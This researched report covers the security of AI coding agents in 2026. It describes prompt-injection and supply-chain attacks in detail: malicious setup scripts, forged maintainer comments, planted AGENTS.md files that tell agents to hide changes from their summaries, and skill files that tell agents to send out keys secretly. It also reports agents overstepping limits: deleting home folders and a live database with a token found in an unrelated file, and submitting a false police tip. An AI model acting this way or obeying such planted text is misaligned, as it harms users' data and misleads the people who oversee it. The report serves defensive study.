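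### Trusting the setup steps

Several demonstrations from 2026 do involve hostile projects. In June, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, described an attack on someone who asks Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. They work with 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. The attack goes through a chain of steps that all look like routine setup:

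1. Claude Code reads the project's setup notes and installs the packages they list.
2. It tries to use the program, which stops with an error message saying that the user must run a setup command first.
3. It runs that command, as anyone fixing the error would.
4. The command starts a script in the project, which fetches a piece of text from the internet and runs it as a command.
5. The attacker, who controls that text, gets remote access to the computer with the user's privileges.

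Claude Code relied on the notes, then the error message, then the script, which ran a command from a source that nobody had looked at. The developer saw only two lines reporting that setup had started and finished. The harmful command wasn't in the project, so the attacker could change it at any time without leaving a trace there for a reviewer to find.

Hall and Engelbrecht say the repository contained no malicious code. The final command was not in the repository, but the project did contain a script that ran whatever it received from the internet, and a person who read the script could have seen that. The harder problem is that few people would read it, and even those who did could not have known in advance what it would do. Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including the contents of any scripts and anything those scripts fetch.

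They don't say which model or permission mode they used, or how many times they tried. Auto mode blocks commands that download and run code, but it might have missed this attack because the agent's own command named only a setup step. The demonstration does show that an agent's willingness to fix errors can help an attacker as well as the user.

A cautious user might ask the agent to check a project for anything suspicious before installing it. In mid-2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, designed an attack that exploits this precaution and called it "Friendly Fire". Its researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a real Python library for looking up places on a map, then asked Claude Code or Codex to perform security testing on it.

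The README recommended running a security check that came with the project. The check started a malicious compiled program, which the agents couldn't read as easily as ordinary code. They relied on the README to learn what the check did, and on the files around the program to learn what the program did. Running a security tool also fitted the job the user had given them.

This worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in auto mode, and with GPT-5.5 in Auto-review. In some runs, Sonnet 5 identified files that weren't part of the original library, and Opus 4.8 found that the program didn't match the source code supposedly used to build it, but both ran the program anyway. These cases are more worrying than a failure to notice the problem, because the agents had the evidence they needed and didn't act on it.

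The AI Now Institute says that it repeated the attack "numerous times, with success", but doesn't say how many attempts it made or how many failed. It concludes that better models can't fix the problem and advises organisations with safety-critical operations not to give untrusted material to an agent that can run code. One demonstration without a success rate can't support the conclusion about models, since later models might well resist the attack. The advice isn't aimed at people with a personal laptop, but a milder version makes sense for them too. An agent that checks a stranger's project should be able to read the files and nothing more. Once the check is finished, the user can start a separate session with permission to run commands.

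### Trusting the label on the text

An agent can also go wrong by misjudging who wrote something. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, July 2026) showed this with a common way of fixing software. A user finds a public discussion of an error on GitHub and tells the agent to apply the fix that the project's maintainer recommends. Anyone can comment there, so specifying the maintainer is a sensible precaution. When a stranger openly suggested a command, the agents generally refused to run it.

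The attacker's comment contained text formatted to look like a second comment from the maintainer. GitHub's own tool returned it to the agent as a single comment with the correct author. But the model has to infer from the text where one comment ends and the next begins, and it mistook part of the attacker's comment for a recommendation by the maintainer. The attack could make Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI run the attacker's command.

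The difference from ordinary prompt injection is easier to see in symbols. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data (such as an author's name supplied by GitHub) and $D_U$ the untrusted data (such as the body of a comment). The attacker adds some text $D_A$ to the untrusted data, which Choi and colleagues write as $D_U \| D_A$. In ordinary prompt injection, the model behaves almost as if that text were part of its instructions:

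$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \| D_A, (D_T, D_U))$$

In the new attack, it behaves almost as if the text were part of the trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \| D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \| D_A, D_U))$$

The instructions $I$ stay the same in the second case. The agent still does exactly what the user asked, but with false information, so a defence that looks for foreign instructions or departures from the task has little to detect.

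A permission prompt may not help much either. All three agents showed one before running the command, but they also included the explanation that the maintainer had recommended it. Even a careful user would see a command that matched the request and came with a good reason. Choi and colleagues expect that many people would approve it, though they didn't test this on users. A user can catch the forgery by opening the discussion in a browser and checking who wrote the comment.

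The researchers measured how often attacks of this kind work using AgentDojo, an established test in which an agent handles simulated email, banking, file storage and similar services. With GPT-5.2, ordinary prompt injection succeeded in 0.2% of 935 attempts, while the new attack succeeded in 49.1% of 108. A filter trained to recognise injected instructions detected none of the 108. A second model, which checked whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request, allowed 94 of them. The results don't show how auto mode would have done, because its classifier, which makes a similar judgment, doesn't see the forged text, and the demonstrations with coding agents used manual approval.

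One of the defences stopped every attack by tracking where each piece of data came from and strictly limiting what the agent could do with it. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%, a drop few users would tolerate.

The forged comment exploits a label inside the data. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes how an attacker can also exploit an agent's trust in a file because of its name. NVIDIA's researchers wrote a harmless-looking library for the programming language Go and added it to a tiny program that printed a greeting. They then asked Codex to change the greeting. When Codex built the program, the library's code ran and wrote a new AGENTS.md into the project. Codex followed this file as if the project's owner had written it.

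The file contained instructions for Codex to add a five-minute delay to the program and not to mention it. Codex added the delay and a code comment in which it asked other AI systems to leave the delay out of their summaries. The summary of the finished work described only the change the user had asked for. Someone who relied on that summary would not have known about the delay, although it was obvious in the changed code.

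NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI in July 2025. OpenAI concluded in August that the attack added no significant risk, because an attacker whose library is already running code can do harm without the agent's help. It planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment. OpenAI's conclusion is probably right for the experiment, which took place in one of Codex's isolated environments, and for the first few minutes on a personal laptop, where the library could steal the user's files directly.

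But the instruction file could still help the attacker later. It might stay in the folder after the user removes the library, and influence an agent that has since gained access to more accounts. The agent's final report is also often the user's only record of an unattended installation. The experiment shows that an attacker can influence the report as well as the work, so the user needs an independent check, such as a list of changed files from Git.

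### Why the results disagree

Attacks succeeded 84% of the time in one test and never in another. Newer models seem to be much better at resisting ordinary prompt injection. The highest success rates come from products of 2025, whereas GPT-5.2, released that December, resisted all but about two of 935 ordinary attacks, and the Claude models of mid-2026 resisted nearly every attack from Trajectory Labs. But none of these studies ran the same attacks on old and new products, so it's impossible to say how much of the drop comes from the models. Some attacks also still work on newer models. "Friendly Fire" was developed for Sonnet 4.6 and then worked unchanged on two newer models and on one from another company.

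The type of attack can matter as much as the model. Choi and colleagues kept GPT-5.2 and the simulated services the same, and the attack success rate rose from 0.2% to 49.1% when they changed what the attacker pretended to be. A company that trains its models against familiar attacks can get excellent scores on tests that use only those attacks.

Real attackers can also keep trying. They can test an attack on the same agent the victim uses, work out why it failed and change it. Trajectory Labs instead tuned its attacks on one model and used them unchanged on the others, which makes the comparison between products fair but probably underestimates a determined attacker. In the experiment with 20 attacks on Cursor, presenting the same attacks differently raised the number of successes from zero to at least 15. Sonnet 5 had no failures in auto mode against Trajectory Labs' fixed attacks, yet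 in the same mode it ran the malicious program in "Friendly Fire". The two tests used slightly different versions of Claude Code, but their results are compatible, since an attack designed around a particular job can work even if prepared attacks on a browsing agent rarely do.

In the Trajectory Labs test, success rates also differed between tasks where the agent received text and tasks where it worked from browser screenshots, and OpenAI's models did worse on the browser tasks. OS-Blind used only screenshots, while the attacks on Cursor and Copilot used only text files. Tests with text, a terminal and an unfamiliar project are the most relevant to software installation. The best data on success rates for that combination are from 2025, and the best recent evidence is from demonstrations without rates.

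Finally, the studies count successes differently, so the same attack on the same agent can produce very different success rates. If an attack works one time in five, a study that averages over every attempt, as Trajectory Labs did, would report 20%. A study that counts a case if any of three runs goes wrong, as OS-Blind does, would report about 49%. A researcher who wants a demonstration can repeat the attack until it works, and would have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

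## Malicious and unowned code found on real machines

Only a few observers have published evidence from outside the laboratory. A startup planted harmless packages and waited for agents to install them, a monitoring company caught an attack on a customer's computer, Google collected suspicious files, and Cursor found a tampered extension in its own marketplace. Together, their findings leave little doubt that agents on real machines sometimes try to run code their users never chose. But some of these observers sell security products, so they have more reason to publish alarming cases than uneventful months.

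### Packages that nobody owned

Some websites publish a file called llms.txt, a short guide to the site for AI agents. On software companies' sites, this file often includes install commands. In August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli startup, reported what can happen when those commands name a package that doesn't exist.

Researchers started with about 15,000 companies and collected files from 6,214 live domains, according to *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026). The domains belonged to defence contractors, large technology firms and Fortune 500 companies. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that on 120 of the sites (about 2%), a file pointed to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered. Heaton (2026), in *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install*, counts 227 install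 commands in those files. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives 237 unowned references and slightly more files, but the difference is too small to matter.

Most of the causes were mundane. Companies had renamed or abandoned packages without updating their documentation, writers had made typos, and some of the text may have come from a language model that invented a plausible name. Some domains had expired, and whoever buys an expired domain controls any script that install commands download from it.

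The researchers registered some of the unclaimed package names and uploaded packages that did nothing except report back when installed. The first report arrived within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company. A report from a second such company followed within the hour, and a few dozen more came later from large firms and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation. According to an account quoted by Schneier (2026) in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, these records pointed to Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from the AI company Nous Research.

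The researchers ran separate tests with five model configurations and two command-line agents, and some tasks named only the vendor. In some of these cases, the agent found the vendor's documentation itself and installed the unregistered package. A user can therefore end up with a stranger's package without pasting in any instructions or seeing the page they came from.

Someone had already used this weakness in a real attack. Clerk, which provides login systems for websites, had included a command in its documentation for agents whose name differed from that of the package containing it. `npx` finds the command in the right package if that package is already installed, but otherwise looks on npm for a package with the command's name. A stranger had registered that name, and the package sent information about the computer to an outside server during installation. 三村 reports that Clerk has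 since changed its documentation to name the correct package.

The experiment is good evidence that coding agents install unvetted packages in real companies, but the researchers haven't named the companies. It's also unclear whether the installations took place on employees' laptops or in disposable containers, where malicious code would do much less damage. The records show which program started an installation, but not where it found the package's name. An agent might have read the name in llms.txt, found it in ordinary documentation or guessed it.

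It would also help to know whether a person, a rule or a second model approved the installations, or whether nobody checked them, because each case would need a different remedy.

A report from a test package can come from a security scanner rather than from an agent or a person who would have been a victim. Sophos, a security company, describes how Claude, during one of Anthropic's tests, found a document that told developers to install a Python package missing from PyPI, the main public registry for Python. Claude registered the name and uploaded malicious code to the real registry. In about an hour, 15 real systems downloaded it, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs new packages to examine them. Hertz's team could exclude simple scanners because it recorded the parent programs, which a count of downloads alone doesn't allow.

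People rarely read llms.txt, so they don't notice mistakes in it, and agents can read documentation and run its commands far more often than people do. These differences explain the risk more convincingly than Heaton's argument that such errors used to be harmless because a developer who tried to install a missing package got an error message and looked for the right one. An agent also gets an error message if the package is missing, and a person who runs the same command after an attacker has registered the name gets the attacker's package too.

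Heaton recommends requiring approval before an agent installs anything and calls this the one control that blocks malicious installs. That is too optimistic, given how many clearly dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved, and an install command copied from a vendor's own website doesn't look dangerous at all. His advice to look up unfamiliar packages is better, because a lookup can show that a package first appeared last week and has no history, which is a reason to stop.

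Deliberate attacks seem to be much rarer than mistakes in these files. Researchers at Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, searched 584,107 files for instructions aimed at AI models (*A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*, 2026). They found only four genuine prompt injections of the most serious kind, including a joke and a security researcher's labelled test. None seemed to be the work of a criminal. The search used fixed phrases, so it would have missed more carefully worded attacks. It also didn't check whether the packages named in install commands existed, so it would have missed Clerk's faulty command.

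Common Crawl also cites a study by Ahrefs, a company that analyses web traffic, in which 97% of llms.txt files received no requests. This is consistent with Hertz's quick results, because website builders generate most of these files automatically for sites that offer no software to install, while agents may read a popular developer tool's documentation all day.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

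Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026, describes a case where a real attacker supplied both the instructions and the code, unlike the llms.txt experiment, where researchers supplied the packages. The company monitors AI agents on its customers' computers, and its product stopped one from installing `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. The company's researchers traced the command to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder.

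The file was about 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news report by the anoni.net community, it contained instructions for Codex to change its own settings for the whole computer, add an MCP server chosen by the attacker and then install the package. The installation appeared near the end of the file, as a step to set up tools before starting the user's task. Forever's product blocked the package before any of its code ran, and npm has since removed it.

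Nobody knew how the file had reached the folder. Forever showed that a web page can save a file there without a click and choose its name and contents. This is a plausible explanation, but the customer or another program could also have put the file there. Operating systems warn people before they open a program from the internet, but AGENTS.md is plain text, so this protection doesn't apply.

Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. Forever treated the AGENTS.md in Downloads as a real threat partly because people do work in that folder. About half of its customers had someone who started a coding agent there, and Claude Code alone had started more than 1,300 sessions there on customers' computers, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026).

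The share of customers is hard to interpret. Forever also says that half of the companies it measured had employees using these agents. If both figures describe the same companies, nearly every company with coding agents had someone running one in Downloads. This is possible in a large company, where one employee is enough, but the share is weak evidence of how often any particular person does it. The 1,300 sessions are also hard to judge without the total number of sessions.

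Forever then tested whether the attack would have worked:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction file | The attacker's AGENTS.md | A CLAUDE.md that the researchers wrote along the same lines |
| What counted as success | Codex ran the program named in the file | Claude Code changed its settings and connected to the researchers' server |
| Success rate | More than 90% | About half |
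| Possible harm | The attacker's code runs on the computer | The attacker captures the login token and takes over the account |

In most of the Codex tests, the program was a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The researchers also ran the complete attack with the real package in an isolated virtual machine, and it worked.

The two agents received different files and had to do different things, so the figures don't show that Claude Code is nearly twice as safe. The figures also come from the company itself, and Cornelißen notes that nobody has checked them independently. Still, a 90% success rate with a file an attacker really used is worrying, especially since the newest agents resisted almost all the prepared attacks in some laboratory tests. Codex treats AGENTS.md files as trusted, which probably helped the attack.

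Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. The companies could still change the design so that an agent ignores instruction files in Downloads by default, or asks the user when one has appeared since the last session. As of 2 November, neither company had publicly responded to the research.

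Until then, users can easily reduce the risk by moving a project out of Downloads before starting an agent. With Claude Code, a project in a subfolder of Downloads is still at risk. Setting the browser to ask where to save each file would also make a silent download easier to notice.

### Suspicious files collected by Google

Google's VirusTotal service runs many antivirus programs on suspicious files that people upload. *Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, May 2026) describes several uploads aimed at people who use coding agents or modern code editors.

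The clearest attack was a project disguised as a coding challenge. Its `tasks.json` file, which a code editor reads when someone opens the folder, had commands that downloaded more code from GitHub and ran it while hiding the details. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, confirmed that it was malicious. The downloaded material resembled campaigns often attributed to North Korea, in which attackers send technical challenges to IT professionals. The attack can begin when a person opens the project, so asking an agent to inspect the folder afterwards could be too late.

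Another upload was a skill with instructions to send API keys, tokens and configuration files to an outside server. The instructions described this as maintenance and said not to mention it to the user because doing so might "cause confusion about the security process". Nearly two months after the upload, no antivirus program had flagged the file. Most antivirus programs look for known malicious code, but this file contained ordinary English sentences.

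Attackers have also placed malicious skills in public registries, where users can install them like any other add-on. Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra report a steady rise since the start of 2026 in skill files uploaded to VirusTotal that contain risky or malicious instructions. They give no numbers and caution that not all of these files were harmful. Some of the rise probably reflects the growing popularity of skills. The uploads also don't show what share of a registry is malicious, because people send VirusTotal the files that worry them, not a random sample.

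Two settings files are harder to classify. Each sent Claude Code's traffic to a third-party server instead of Anthropic's and included a key for that server. Whoever ran the server could read the user's prompts and code and alter the replies to make the agent do something harmful. But the services may also have been selling cheap access to Claude, so some users might have installed the files on purpose. One service accepted only cryptocurrency and had no identifiable company behind it, which is a good reason not to trust it with private code but doesn't prove theft.

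Google has an interest in these examples because it sells the AI analysis that flagged them. An upload also doesn't show that the file harmed anyone, because it could have come from a victim, a researcher who found the file online, or an attacker testing whether antivirus programs would catch it. The samples are strong evidence that people are writing malicious files for coding tools, but much weaker evidence about how many users have run them.

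### Tampered copies of the agents themselves

On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension, which adds Anthropic's agent to the editor, for about 11 hours. The tampered version contained malicious code, and Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, so some users may have received the code without opening a project or giving an agent a task.

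The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. It sent the attacker the names of the computer and user, the public internet address and the email address in the user's Git settings, among other details. It collected the names of environment variables but not their values, which often include API keys. It also tried to give the attacker remote access through SSH. Cursor says this failed on most Windows and macOS computers because turning on the SSH service requires administrator privileges.

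That limited the damage but didn't clean the computer. The attacker's SSH key and the settings that kept the malicious code running could remain, and updating the extension to version 2.1.314 didn't remove them. Anyone who had received an affected version, 2.1.312 or 2.1.313, needed to check for them separately.

The malicious version appeared under Anthropic's verified account on Cursor's marketplace. An Anthropic employee wrote that someone had used access to the marketplace to upload a copy that Anthropic had neither built nor published, and that nobody had broken into Anthropic's systems or its employees' laptops. The cause was still unclear as of 2 November, and *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* reports that neither company had explained it.

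In February 2026, a compromised release of the coding agent Cline installed OpenClaw on users' machines, though they hadn't asked for it. OpenClaw is also an AI agent and can act on a user's computer. Because it has legitimate uses, a scan for known malware might not flag it.

In both cases, the user trusted a familiar product, and someone had changed what it installed. Neither case depended on prompt injection on the user's machine. Permission prompts and automated reviewers wouldn't have stopped the tampered Claude Code extension, because they check only the agent's tool calls. Turning off automatic updates would have protected people who didn't update during those 11 hours, but it would also delay security fixes. Waiting a day or two is a reasonable compromise for updates that don't fix an urgent flaw.

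### When the person runs the command

Since March 2026, security researchers have used the name InstallFix for attacks that use fake install pages. The attacker copies a popular tool's install page, replaces the command with a malicious one and waits for somebody to paste it into a terminal. The victim wants to install something and expects an unfamiliar command, so the request seems normal.

If the user pastes the command into an agent instead, the agent might catch the problem by comparing the web address in the command with the tool's official site, reading the script before running it and checking how old a package is. Few people make all these checks themselves before installing a program. Claude Code's auto mode might also block the command.

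A person looking at a fake page might notice a misspelled address or remember arriving through an advertisement, but an agent that receives only the pasted text has neither clue. If the first command fails, a person might give up, while an agent told to finish the job may try other ways to get the same malicious program.

Checking a command against official documentation works well for spotting fake pages, but it could have made the Clerk attack more convincing because the dangerous command was in the vendor's real documentation. Looking up the package's owner and history would have been more useful in that case. A careful agent should do both, and the user can ask for this before the agent installs anything: "Find the project's official repository, check who publishes each package you plan to install, and show me anything new or unfamiliar."

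This advice can't help someone installing their first coding agent, because they don't yet have an agent to check the page. They are better off typing the vendor's known address than following a search advertisement.

### Counts without a total

These cases don't show how often things go wrong when agents install software, because none of them includes a count of the installations that went well.

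| What observers counted | What they would also need to count |
|---|---|
| 120 sites whose files named unowned packages or domains | How often agents run the install commands on those sites |
| A few dozen reports from the test packages | All packages that agents installed in the same period |
| One blocked installation from a planted AGENTS.md | All installations by agents on the computers Forever monitors |
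| Up to 5,000 users affected by the tampered extension | All users who install or update such extensions, including on days without an attack |
| Malicious files uploaded to VirusTotal | How many people used those files, and how many used harmless ones |

Suppose that 40 of the researchers' test packages reached real machines through coding agents. They would make up 0.4% of installations if agents installed 10,000 packages in that time, or 0.0004% if agents installed 10 million. Both totals are invented, and the experiment gives no reason to prefer either. Either percentage would also count harmless packages that researchers had deliberately placed where agents might find them, not installations that harmed someone.

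The 1,300 sessions in Downloads were in Claude Code, but the planted file targeted Codex, so dividing Forever's one attack by those sessions would not give a valid attack rate.

The known cases probably leave out many attacks. Forever's alert came from a package already known to be malicious, so a new malicious package might have gone unnoticed. Most of these observers also watch companies, which pay for monitoring and have staff to investigate alerts. If a package copies a browser session from a personal laptop, the laptop's owner may never connect a later account theft with something an agent installed weeks earlier.

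The companies that make the agents could produce a much better estimate. With users' consent, they could record the name and version of every package their agents install, then check which ones the registries later remove as malicious. They could publish the number of affected installations alongside the total number of installations, with separate counts for personal and company machines. This would miss malicious packages that nobody discovers, but it would establish a minimum rate of malicious installations.

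## Accidental damage without an attacker

A coding agent can do serious damage without any malicious text or package. In 2026, several people reported that an agent had deleted their files during ordinary work, such as making a backup or clearing out temporary files. None of the main cases began with pasted setup instructions, but an installation involves many of the same steps. The agent creates temporary folders, tests things in them and cleans up after failed attempts, all with the user's privileges.

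### Overreach and misjudged scope

Two of the causes Anthropic lists for dangerous actions can lead to accidental damage without an attacker. The agent may overreach, for example by using a password it happened to find, or it may misjudge the scope of its action, for example by treating a shared database as a test copy.

Anthropic keeps an internal log of incidents in which its agents misbehaved. In one, Claude misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel versions of a project) from a remote Git repository. In another, it uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. In a third, it tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes all three to overreach.

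Other examples adapted from the log show how the two causes differ. One agent got a login error partway through a task and began searching the computer's settings for other credentials. It knew what it was looking for, but nobody had said it could use those credentials. Another agent, told to "cancel my job", chose the job with the most similar name on a shared cluster and tried to delete it. The user had authorised a cancellation, but that job might have belonged to somebody else.

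Preventing overreach depends on knowing what the user has allowed, and preventing misjudged scope on knowing facts about the machine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, auto mode's reviewer correctly identified an action as destructive but wrongly classified it as approved by the user.

The log is useful because Anthropic could examine the sessions instead of relying on an upset user's memory. But Anthropic chose which incidents to publish and gives no total. Its engineers also work on shared infrastructure that most laptop owners don't have.

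### Three deletions in August and September

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes a Reddit post by a developer who had asked Claude Opus 5 to back up their system. The agent was using a Unix-style shell on Windows, where `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`. It apparently mistook this unfamiliar path for a backup it had put in the wrong place, and deleted the folder.

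The folder was the developer's user profile, which on Windows normally includes the desktop, documents and program settings. The agent then replied, "Sorry, typo." The developer described the loss as the "entire drive", although the command targeted only the profile. The permission setting is unknown, as is whether the developer recovered anything. The agent caused the damage by misjudging the command's scope, but a backup doesn't normally require deleting anything, so a user who saw the command in a permission prompt would have had good reason to refuse it.

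Later in August, an agent deleted a developer's home folder while testing a safeguard against exactly this kind of accident. Guillemot (2026), in *Bad news*, describes the sequence:

1. He asked Claude Fable to give each agent its own temporary space inside `/tmp`, because agents were filling his disk with files they never removed.
2. Fable wrote a script to check whether an agent was still running before deleting its files. Guillemot said it seemed too complicated.
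3. Fable started a critical review of its own design, which he hadn't requested. The review twice triggered a safety classifier, which switched the session to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.
4. Opus 4.8 noted that a link inside `/tmp` might cause the script to delete files elsewhere. It wrote a new deletion script that was supposed to work only inside `/tmp`.
5. To prove that the script would refuse other folders, Opus 4.8 told it to delete the home folder. The script did so.

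Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* puts the loss at 700 GB and a week's work. The files Guillemot had wanted to delete, in `/tmp`, survived. Much of the loss wasn't permanent, because many of the files were also on GitHub and he used Codex to piece others together from fragments and copies left on the disk.

Guillemot doesn't say which permission mode he used. Tom's Hardware suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed, which is possible, but nobody knows whether Fable would have chosen a safer test. The test was the bigger mistake, because a failure would destroy what the script was meant to protect. A folder of worthless files would have tested the script just as well.

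The largest case by number of files came in September. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* is based on a Reddit post that has since disappeared, so the details depend on the developer's account. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest version. The developer was repairing software for analysing historical stock-option data, and had told Claude Code to work on copies and leave the original files alone. The first ten of eleven jobs went well.

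The eleventh was to rebuild a test copy that the developer called the "mirror". It contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like folders but lead to another location, in this case the live files. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent had written the cleanup script itself. The script followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files. Only about 7,300 of them were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. The script deleted nearly 500 live files a second, so the developer had little chance to notice and stop it.

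The agent promptly told the developer to stop and read its message because it had broken something. By then the script had also deleted most of what the project's Git repository needed to restore earlier versions. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the history as unrecoverable. The permission setting is also unknown in this case.

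### How a safe deletion becomes a destructive one

An invented example shows why a cleanup script can look correct and still do this. Suppose that Ana asks an agent to test Photo Sorter on her Windows laptop without changing her photographs. To save space, the agent links to her library instead of copying it:

```
C:\Test\photo-sorter\
    report.txt
    library  ->  C:\Users\Ana\Pictures
```

When the test is over, the agent writes a script to delete every file in `C:\Test\photo-sorter` and its subfolders. It sensibly adds a check that each file's path begins with `C:\Test\photo-sorter`. But the script opens `library` as if it were an ordinary folder, and finds a photograph there:

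| | Path |
|---|---|
| What the script checks | `C:\Test\photo-sorter\library\wedding.jpg` |
| Where the file really is | `C:\Users\Ana\Pictures\wedding.jpg` |

The first path passes the check, so the script deletes the photograph. Deleting only the link would have left the photographs untouched. A safe script has to work out where each path leads, or remove links without following them. It also has to recognise every kind of link. Windows supports both junctions and symbolic links, and a check for symbolic links can miss junctions. Links are common in software projects. For example, pnpm uses them to connect a project to its packages.

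If Ana had to approve the cleanup herself, she might see only a command such as `python cleanup.py`. Anthropic designed auto mode's reviewer to also evaluate the contents of a script that the agent has written. It receives the agent's earlier commands too, so it might detect that the agent had created the link. But it doesn't receive command output, so it normally couldn't detect a link that existed before the session.

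A variable can cause the same accident. On macOS and Linux, `HOME` normally contains the location of the user's home folder. An agent testing a program might set `HOME` to `/tmp/photo-test` so that the program saves its settings there, and later run `rm -rf "$HOME"` to clean up. If that command runs in a new shell, `HOME` has its usual value again, and the command deletes `/home/ana` instead.

OpenAI found a similar fault in Codex. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on "a handful of reports" of unexpected deletions by GPT-5.6. Most often, the model had tried to use `HOME` for a temporary folder and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. The users had usually turned on full access and had neither the sandbox nor auto-review to stop the command.

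Even one or two stray characters in a command can be enough to delete a user's files. In December, Willison (2025) quoted a command in which Claude Code listed three project folders to delete and then added `~/`, the user's whole home folder.

Some users report losses that OpenAI's explanation may not cover. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says Codex deleted about 240 GB after they asked it to move some downloaded code to another drive. The user had redirected several Windows folders, including Downloads and Documents, to that drive, and this could have caused much the same error as a link. Another user in the thread says the Documents folder on a friend's Mac emptied on 22 September, the day they first used the Codex app, with full access turned off.

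The Mac report would be more worrying if Codex deleted the files, because the sandbox should have prevented that. But losing files on the day of an installation doesn't prove the agent deleted them. In another case, a developer publicly blamed Claude Code for repeatedly wiping unsaved changes to a project, then discovered that a tool they had built was doing it.

### The PocketOS database

An agent can also destroy data on other computers if it finds the right credential. This happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car rental firms. Its founder, Crane, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing.

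The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could also delete databases. The agent deleted the live database and its most recent backups with a single request, and the whole thing took nine seconds.

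Both causes of accidents were present. The agent overreached by using a token it had found and deleting something without being asked, and it appears to have misjudged what the deletion would affect. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane treats this as a confession, but Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* points out that a model generates such text from patterns in its training and the conversation. The explanation may be right, but the record of the request is much better evidence.

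Crane wrote his account about 30 hours after the deletion, when his newest usable backup was three months old. Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer got everything back, and Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

The two companies disagree about the token and the backups. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to particular tasks or environments. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make that choice obvious. Crane also cites Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says Railway kept separate disaster backups elsewhere and that the ordinary ones had only appeared to be unavailable. Either way,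 the customer couldn't restore recent data without Railway's help.

Later retellings have changed important details. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says the agent found an Amazon cloud key, deleted the database and then looked for the backups. Crane describes a Railway token and one request that deleted both the database and the backups. Smith's version suggests the agent deliberately went after the backups, whereas in Crane's they were deleted as a side effect.

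Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* partly blames a decision to give the agent access to the live system. According to Crane, nobody knowingly gave it that access, but leaving a powerful token in a file the agent could read had the same effect. Many personal laptops contain similar tokens.

### Unintended actions on websites

Restoring files can't undo some accidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases where Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or payment, and got around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it had identified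 had minimal real-world impact.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 made up a sighting near the scene of an unsolved killing and submitted it through a police tip form. The model was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. The police system marked the tip as spam and nobody investigated it, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

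Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This was better than just adding forms to the list of forbidden actions, because nobody can list everything an agent might do. A user who types "don't delete anything and don't buy anything" before an installation has the same problem, since the agent could still post part of the user's settings file in a question on a public forum.

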